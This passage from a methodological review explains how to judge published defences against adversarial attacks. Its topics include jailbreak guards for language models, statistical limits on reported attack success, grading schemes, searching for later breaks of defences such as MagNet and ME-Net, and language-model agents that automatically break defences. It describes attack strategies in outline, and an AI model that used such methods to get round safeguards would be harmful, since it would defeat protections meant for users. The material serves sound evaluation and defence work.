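Without the guard, the disguised attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the main model and the type of disguise. The guard lowered that rate by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points, about 2.5 to 6 times as much, when it read the original request. No guard in actual use could read the original request, because the attacker disguises it to prevent that.

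For another defence, the largest measured benefit fell from 63 points to a statistically insignificant 3 when the defence had access only to what the attacker had sent. The researchers collected the two results on different days, so changes in the main model could explain some of the drop. When they repeated four of the seven comparisons in a single session, the unrealistic access still inflated the benefit by 23 to 49 points. The unrealistic access made no significant difference to a third defence, which rewords each request several times and takes a vote on the responses.

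To measure a guard's benefit, a reviewer needs the attack success rate with and without the guard. The guard's share of the system's refusals doesn't show this, because the main model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. The share does show whether the guard did anything at all. In one comparison, a system refused all 100 harmful requests, and its guard produced 99 of those refusals. The other system refused 91 of 100, and its guard produced none of them.

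Zhang and colleagues think the mistake is easy to make because some benchmark files store the original and the disguised request next to each other. They checked the code of four other projects and found this risk in some, but they found no published results that the mistake had inflated. The problem may therefore be rare, but it takes little effort to record which text each part of a defence received, and to ask the developers when the paper doesn't make this clear.

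### No successes in 100 attempts

Papers on language models often report that no attack succeeded. How much this shows depends on the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest p that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

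(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

If all n attack attempts fail, the upper 95% confidence limit on the attack's success rate is roughly 3/n. A team that wants to rule out a success rate above 0.1% at that confidence level therefore needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes.

If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who reports "0% attack success" after 100 attempts hasn't ruled out a 3% success rate.

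The attempts also have to be independent. If the 100 prompts are ten rewordings each of ten basic attacks, and the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to ten attempts than to 100, and the limit for ten attempts is 26%. If a search attack makes 250 tries on each of 40 tasks, the share of tasks that an attacker can complete within 250 tries is estimated from 40 results, not 10,000.

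Most importantly, the limit applies only to the attack tested. The 2025 re-test of language-model defences showed that an adaptive search can do much better than fixed attacks. Running the fixed attacks a million times would have given a very precise estimate of their success rate, but would not have shown how often an adaptive search succeeds.

Readers often have to calculate these limits themselves. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

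### Why results can rarely be pooled

Medical reviewers often combine several trials of a treatment into one estimate, which is more precise than the estimate any single trial gives. This makes sense if the trials measure roughly the same thing, but tests of defences usually don't. Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models and decided not to pool the results, because the studies used different benchmarks, threat models and judges.

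Suppose one team replays 500 fixed prompts against a defence without success, and another team's adaptive attack works on 45 of 50 tasks. Pooling the results gives 45 successes out of 550, or 8%, which matches neither attacker's chance of success. An attacker who copies the fixed prompts will almost always fail, while one who adapts the attack will succeed about 90% of the time. The fixed prompts dominate the pooled figure only because they were easier to run in large numbers.

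Different judges can cause similar trouble. If s is the true success rate, a judge that recognises a share h of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures will report

s × h + (1 − s) × f

If 5% of attacks succeed and the judge correctly labels 80% of those successes, the reported success rate is 13.5% when the judge also mislabels 10% of failed attacks as successes, but about 5% when it mislabels only 1%. Two papers using different judges could therefore report very different rates for the same outputs.

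Search budgets and datasets also differ. A rate for one attempt measures something different from a rate for 100 attempts, and a reviewer can't convert one into the other without knowing how strongly the attempts depend on each other.

Even when two attacks fit the same threat model and use the same model and test pictures, averaging their results is a mistake, because each robust accuracy is an upper bound and the lowest is the most informative. In the invented results above, the 62% and 55% at a limit of eight levels give a bound of 55%, not 58.5%, which is their average. Averaging is reasonable when researchers repeat the same test, for example to reduce the effect of random variation between runs.

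Ulurmak and Kurban recorded each attack result with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and each defence result with how much the defence reduced the model's usefulness. When a paper left out these details, they kept only a narrower claim in words. They avoided pooling results, and also avoided vote counting, which compares how many papers support a defence with how many don't. Vote counting would treat ten weak tests as better evidence than one strong one.

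### Adding up points or capping the grade

Many reviewers turn their notes into a quality score. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) used five items, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. A total of up to 2 is low, 2.5 to 3 is medium and 3.5 to 5 is high. The items, as they describe them, suit a review rather than a defence paper, and they applied them to their own review. They gave it full marks for its stated objective, selection criteria, method of synthesis and information about each study, but half a point for assessing the quality of the studies, which they had "performed, but not reported". The total was 4.5, or "high-quality", and would still have been high, at 4, with no points for that item.

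The same problem is more serious when reviewers add up points for defences. As an illustration, take an invented defence for the bank's photograph checker that removes fine detail from each picture before classifying it. The developers state their threat model, report clean accuracy with and without the defence, publish the code and the model, and list the settings of five standard attacks. Robust accuracy is 71%. They never tried an attack designed to survive the removal of fine detail. On a five-item scale with the same bands, the defence scores as follows:

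| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Clear threat model | 1 |
| Clean performance | 1 |
| Public code and model | 1 |
| Attacks and settings described | 1 |
| Adaptive test | 0 |
| Total | 4 (high) |

If the developers had kept the code private and left out the attack settings, the total would have been 2, or low. Good reporting alone therefore raised the grade from low to high, with the same pictures, attacks and 71%.

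Giving the adaptive test more points doesn't easily solve this. If it is worth w points and the other four items are worth 1 each, the invented defence gets 4 / (4 + w) of the maximum. Bringing that share down to 40%, the upper limit of the low band, requires w to be at least 6, which would make the adaptive test worth more than the other four items combined.

A simpler solution is to let serious gaps limit the grade. One possible rule is:

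| What the evidence includes | Highest possible grade |
|---|---|
| No clear threat model, or no test under attack | Very low |
| Static attacks only | Low |
| An adaptive attack with an unexplained warning sign | Low |
| A sound adaptive attack by the developers | Moderate |
| Sound adaptive attacks by the developers and an independent team | High |

Other shortcomings can lower the grade further, but good reporting can't raise it above the limit. The invented defence gets "low" because its developers used only static attacks. If a rival's developers ran a sound adaptive attack but published no code and only partly described their settings and clean performance, the rival would get 3 points, fewer than the invented defence. The capped rule would still allow it a grade of "moderate". That ranking is more useful to a bank that expects attackers to adapt.

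Zimmermann and colleagues make a good argument for strictness. They compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof, which readers would reject for one faulty step, even if the other steps were clearly written and nobody had disproved the theorem. Similarly, they think readers should assume that a defence is not robust until a sound evaluation suggests otherwise.

Capped grades have drawbacks too. Reviewers must judge whether an adaptive attack was sound, which takes more expertise than checking whether the code is public, and they may disagree. Two people should grade a sample independently and compare results, as they would when screening papers. The grades are also coarse. A defence that withstood five very different static attacks gets the same "low" as one that withstood a single attack, so readers need to see the recorded items as well as the grade.

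Certified defences need a separate rule, because their guarantee doesn't depend on any attack. A reviewer can check the proof, the limit it covers and whether the code matches the proof, then grade the claim within that limit. Claims beyond that limit need an adaptive test, as with any other defence.

A paper may also deserve different grades for different claims, and Ulurmak and Kurban judged each claim separately. The developers of the invented defence have shown little about attackers who adapt. But if their five attacks represent what careless attackers download and run, the 71% is reasonable evidence that the defence stops many of those attackers, and a reviewer can grade that narrower claim higher.

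## Checking whether a defence was broken after publication

A grade based on a defence's original paper can soon go out of date, because most breaks appear after that paper. *ME-Net* (May 2019) describes a defence that deletes random pixels from a picture, estimates the missing values and classifies the result. It reports better robustness than earlier defences on several datasets.

In November 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* correctly reported that ME-Net had withstood its tests, but suggested combining two known attack techniques, one that approximates the missing gradient and one that averages over the defence's random choices. Three months later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tried this combination, and ME-Net's robust accuracy fell from 35% to 15%. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, a survey published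 in July 2020, five months after this attack, was already out of date on ME-Net because it gives only the developers' claim that their method reduces the effect of adversarial changes.

### Searching forwards from the defence

A forward citation search looks through later papers that cite the defence. To find breaks, a reviewer can work through these steps:

1. List every version of the defence's paper, because citations may be split between the preprint and the conference version. Note the threat model that each version claims.
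2. Search the citing papers for the defence's name and for words such as "bypass", "evade", "adaptive" and "not robust".
3. Open any citing paper that tests several defences, whatever its title.
4. Read the developers' code repository and the latest version of their preprint for corrections, warnings and changes to the method.
5. Search separately for preprints and short notes, without filtering by peer review, length or document type.
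6. Look for the defence on public benchmarks such as RobustBench.
7. Repeat the search for each break, to find replies, repairs and further attacks.
8. Save the date, the sources and the search terms, even if nothing turns up.

The third step matters because many papers that break a defence don't have its name in their title. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covers thirteen defences, including ME-Net, but a title search for "ME-Net" would miss it. A reviewer can also find a break through the references of a later paper. For example, *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites both the MagNet defence and a 2017 paper that broke it.

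Absence from a benchmark tells a reviewer little. ME-Net, for example, doesn't meet RobustBench's entry rules because it deletes pixels at random.

### Recording what the search finds

A column headed "Broken: yes/no" is too crude, because attacks can leave some protection and researchers can disagree about what a defence claimed. Five categories cover most cases:

| Status | When to use it |
|---|---|
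| Full break | The attack removes nearly all the protection within the claimed threat model |
| Partial break | The claim was too high, but some robustness remains |
| Disputed break | Researchers disagree about the threat model or the test |
| Repaired | The developers changed the defence after a break |
| No break found | The search found none by the recorded date |

ME-Net was partly broken. The re-test reduced its accuracy under attack to 15% when used alone, and from 50% to 32% when combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gives more than 40% on the same type of network, so adding ME-Net made the model less robust. But some of the 15% may be real robustness, because training on damaged and restored pictures seems to have made the classifier itself slightly robust. When the researchers removed the step that deletes and restores pixels and attacked only the classifier,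 they could not get its accuracy below 10%.

For a partial break, reviewers should also record why the testers stopped. In another case from the same paper, the researchers reduced a detector's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, then found that doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered it by only about one more percentage point. That makes it less likely that they stopped too early.

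The guided denoiser, a neural network that cleans each picture before classification, is a disputed case. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, reported that it made a classifier more robust to white-box and black-box attacks, and the defence won a competition at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the defended classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a standard attack on the complete system, under a smaller limit on changes to the picture than the original paper considered.

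The dispute is about the term "white-box", which Liao and colleagues used for an attacker who knew the classifier but did not know that a denoiser was in use. On a strict reading, Athalye and Carlini went beyond the claimed threat model. They reply that a serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present, and that even black-box attackers are normally allowed to know that one is. Their argument is convincing for most deployments, but a reviewer should still record both the original claim and the kind of attacker that defeated the defence.

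A repaired defence needs a new entry linked to the old one. It also needs a new test, because an attack on a modified defence counts as adaptive only if it takes the modification into account, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out.

### An audit of ten defences

Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (2024), a white paper from the Dutch research institute TNO, sorted published defences by the stage of a model's life at which they act. They took a sample of papers from Scopus and screened it with ASReview. Their table for the input stage lists ten defences, each with its original paper but no later breaks. Checking the table against papers published before 2024 gives these results:

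| Defence | Break published | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | June 2017 | Both squeezing methods evaded in 99–100% of cases | Full |
| MagNet | November 2017 | Attack success of 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10 | Full |
| Thermometer encoding | February 2018 | 0% accuracy alone, 30% with adversarial training | Full alone, partial combined |
| Defense-GAN | February 2018 | 55% accuracy | Partial |
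| Guided denoiser | April 2018 | 0% accuracy | Disputed |
| ME-Net | February 2020 | 15% accuracy alone, 32% with adversarial training | Partial |
| Data compression | February 2018 | JPEG compression defeated in another team's defence | Similar defence broken |
| DeepCloak | – | – | Not checked |
| Sequence squeezing | – | – | Not checked |
| Reformers/autoencoders | – | – | Not checked |

At least six of the ten therefore had a published break or a disputed one, and all six results were public at least three years before the white paper. The audit began with well-known defences that seemed likely to have been attacked, so six in ten isn't a failure rate. Nobody searched for breaks of the three defences marked "not checked", so they may or may not have one.

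The MagNet result is the clearest, because the attackers kept to the original threat model. MagNet rejects pictures that look unlike ordinary ones and slightly alters the rest to make them look more ordinary. Its developers assumed an attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use, but doesn't have the defence's parameters. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained their own copies of the defence and found adversarial examples that fooled them. Nearly all of these examples also fooled the real defence. The attack had to change the pictures about 37% more than without MagNet on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10. The public code didn't include the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet, so Carlini and Wagner wrote it themselves.

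Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours in a picture or smooths neighbouring pixels, then checks whether the classifier's answer changes. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked each method separately. Smoothing gave no extra protection. Reducing MNIST digits to pure black and white forced the attacker to change them almost three times as much, but the attack still worked on every digit in a sample of up to 100. They also evaded the full detector and found it not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

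Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, largely answer the possible objection that this is another disputed break because the developers had tested feature squeezing only against attackers who didn't know about it. They got past the detector by running the existing attacks with stronger settings, so it also failed against attacks of the kind it was supposed to stop.

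*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also found pictures that Defense-GAN's generative model can produce but the classifier gets wrong. A perfect version of the defence would leave these pictures unchanged, and its accuracy would be 0% instead of 55%. The actual defence survives some attacks because it searches imperfectly for the closest picture the model can produce, so improving the search might make the defence weaker.

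The autoencoder entry shows why a reviewer should open the cited paper. The white paper cites *Neural Trojans*, which is about backdoors. A reviewer who didn't check could easily record the attack that broke MagNet in this row, because MagNet also uses autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it. But that was an evasion attack, and it does not show whether a backdoor defence works.

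Brink and colleagues state that they did not verify whether the defences are effective in practice, and they warn that researchers often evaluate defences incorrectly. They advise readers to check a defence's claims before using it and to review its effectiveness periodically. They add that an imperfect defence can still be useful if it makes attacks require enough resources to deter the attacker.

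Brink and colleagues give defensive distillation as an example of a defence whose evaluation was faulty. The method trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first one instead of on plain labels. Its developers reported promising results in 2016, but by 2017 another team had used stronger attacks to show that it was much less robust than claimed. Brink and colleagues say the defence failed in a scenario closer to the real world, which is slightly misleading because the main change was a better attack, not a more realistic setting.

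They could have applied the same caution to the table in their own white paper. They call feature squeezing "promising" without mentioning either break. Elsewhere, they cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* to explain why hiding gradients doesn't work, but they don't mention that the same paper attacks thermometer encoding and Defense-GAN. Five papers cover the attacks on all six defences, and one of them was already in their bibliography. Adding a column for later attacks would have made the table much more useful to someone choosing a defence.

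### Testing defences again

If a search finds no independent test, reviewers can run one themselves. They should first reproduce the original result to make sure they have the right model and that it works. The team that re-tested ME-Net used the developers' code and models, and reproduced the original figures of 35% and 50% before changing anything. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random choices of pixels at each step, which was enough to produce the lower figures.

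Some defences take too much computing time to test fully. Adversarial training for one version of ME-Net would have needed about ten years of processor time, so the team left that version out.

Language-model agents could take over some of this work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how well agents do it. They automatically filtered 612,495 papers down to 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples, then chose 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other. They could run the code for only 46 of these, mostly because the rest used outdated software or lacked instructions. The 46 papers yielded 40 working repositories with 51 implementations. They added 24 simplified versions of published defences, originally written as teaching exercises.

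An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy:

| Model | Simplified code (24) | Real code (51) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 (75%) | 6 or 9 (12% or 18%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 (54%) | 11 (22%) |

The paper gives two different counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real code. The agent did far better on simplified code by either count, so results from teaching exercises would have greatly overstated how useful it was to a reviewer.

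The agent's failures are better evidence of software problems than of strong defences. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 implementations into a form it could run and obtained usable gradients for 22 of those. It then carried out a single-step attack on 13 and a full attack on 11. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Giving the agent the paper that described how a defence had been broken did not significantly help.

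A failed attack by one of these agents is therefore almost no evidence that a defence is strong. A successful attack is worth following up, but Carlini and colleagues warn against treating it as a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defences or used poor settings for them. A reviewer should check that the attack stayed within the limits and that the code matches the published defence.

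These rates are now mainly of historical interest because much more capable models have appeared since. Carlini and colleagues expected rapid progress, noting that agents had gone from solving 4% to 55% of the tasks in a programming benchmark in under a year. A reviewer who wants to use an agent today should first test it on a few defences with known breaks and a few that have held up well.

### Auto-ART and its claims

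*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an automatic testing package with more than 50 attacks. The software first screens a model for gradient masking and estimates its robustness, then chooses which attacks to run. It could save reviewers a lot of time, but the evidence for it is weaker than the abstract suggests.

Talluri states in the abstract that Auto-ART correctly identifies gradient masking in 92% of the cases it flags. The experiment instead measured how many of 12 set-ups already known to mask gradients the software detected. Talluri had also chosen the detection threshold to reach at least 92% on known cases of this kind, so the result shows that the threshold met its target, not how well the software would work on new defences. He gives no false-alarm rate for models that don't mask gradients.

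A more basic problem is that the main detection signal can miss a defence that rounds pixel values. As Talluri defines it, the signal measures the average size of the gradient and raises a flag when this is too large, but rounding can make the gradient zero. Two other signals might pick up such a defence, but the software sounds the alarm only if at least two of the three raise a flag.

The robustness estimate did better. Talluri compared it with AutoAttack results for ten RobustBench models, and it ranked the more robust model first in 42 of the 45 pairs. This is good agreement, but RobustBench already excludes most models without usable gradients, so these are the easiest models to rank. The claimed thirtyfold speedup is also uncertain. It is consistent with the time of about 360 seconds given in the text for a full AutoAttack run, but a table in the same paper lists 1,080 to 5,420 seconds.

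Talluri also reports that robustness to one type of change can hide weakness to others. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 percentage points, but according to the results section that gap is 11.2 points, and 23.5 is the drop from the usual single-type test to the worst case. The general finding is still plausible and gives reviewers a reason to test several types of change. Talluri acknowledges that he tested only CIFAR-10 models and that the thresholds may need adjusting for others. Until someone tests Auto-ART independently, it is better used to decide which defences to examine first than to clear any of them.

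### When nobody has tried

A defence may have no published break simply because nobody has attacked it. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to cover eight or more at once. An obscure defence with an unusual design might never be included.

The calculation for weak tests also applies to missing breaks. Suppose 20% of defences are robust. If researchers publish breaks for only one in ten of the others, a defence without a published break has a 22% chance of being robust. If they publish breaks for nine in ten, the chance is 71%. The lack of a published break is therefore much stronger evidence of robustness when several capable teams have attacked the defence. Reviewers should record the number of independent tests next to the defence's status, even when that number is zero.

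Others object that repeated checking takes too much work. A citation search for one defence might take an hour, so checking 40 defences twice a year would take 80 hours annually. New tests can take much longer. The model calls in *AutoAdvExBench* cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, but the researchers spent up to several hours on each repository trying to make the code run.

Reviewers should first check the defences that a review recommends or that readers already use, because missing a break in one of these would do the most harm. They need to recheck a fully broken defence only if its developers repair it. Citation alerts can further reduce the work of checking.

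### Keeping a review up to date

Some reviewers publish a living review, repeating the search on a stated schedule and revising their conclusions when the evidence changes. This suits a field in which breaks appear quickly. MagNet, the guided denoiser and ME-Net were all broken within a year of their first publication, so an annual check would have found all three breaks long before 2024.

Searching for new defences takes much more work than checking old ones. Brink and colleagues' Scopus search on adversarial machine learning and cybersecurity found 5,415 papers from 2023, which is more than 100 a week and about 40% more than from 2022. A small team could search for new defences once a year but check the ones it recommends every three months.

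Reviewers can mark a defence "break reported" as soon as someone reports a break, then change this to a full or partial break once the developers accept the result or someone else reproduces it. If reviewers wait for peer review, readers may go on using a defence that no longer works, but a hasty preprint could also be wrong. Carlini and Wagner published their attack code for MagNet, which makes their result much easier to reproduce.

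Leaderboards can do part of this work. Talluri calls RobustBench a living leaderboard but notes that its set of attacks is fixed, so it may list a new model quickly but miss a new kind of attack on an older model. A living review also needs money and people for as long as it runs. If these run out, the reviewers should close it and put the date of the last check next to each defence, because readers may otherwise assume that somebody is still checking.
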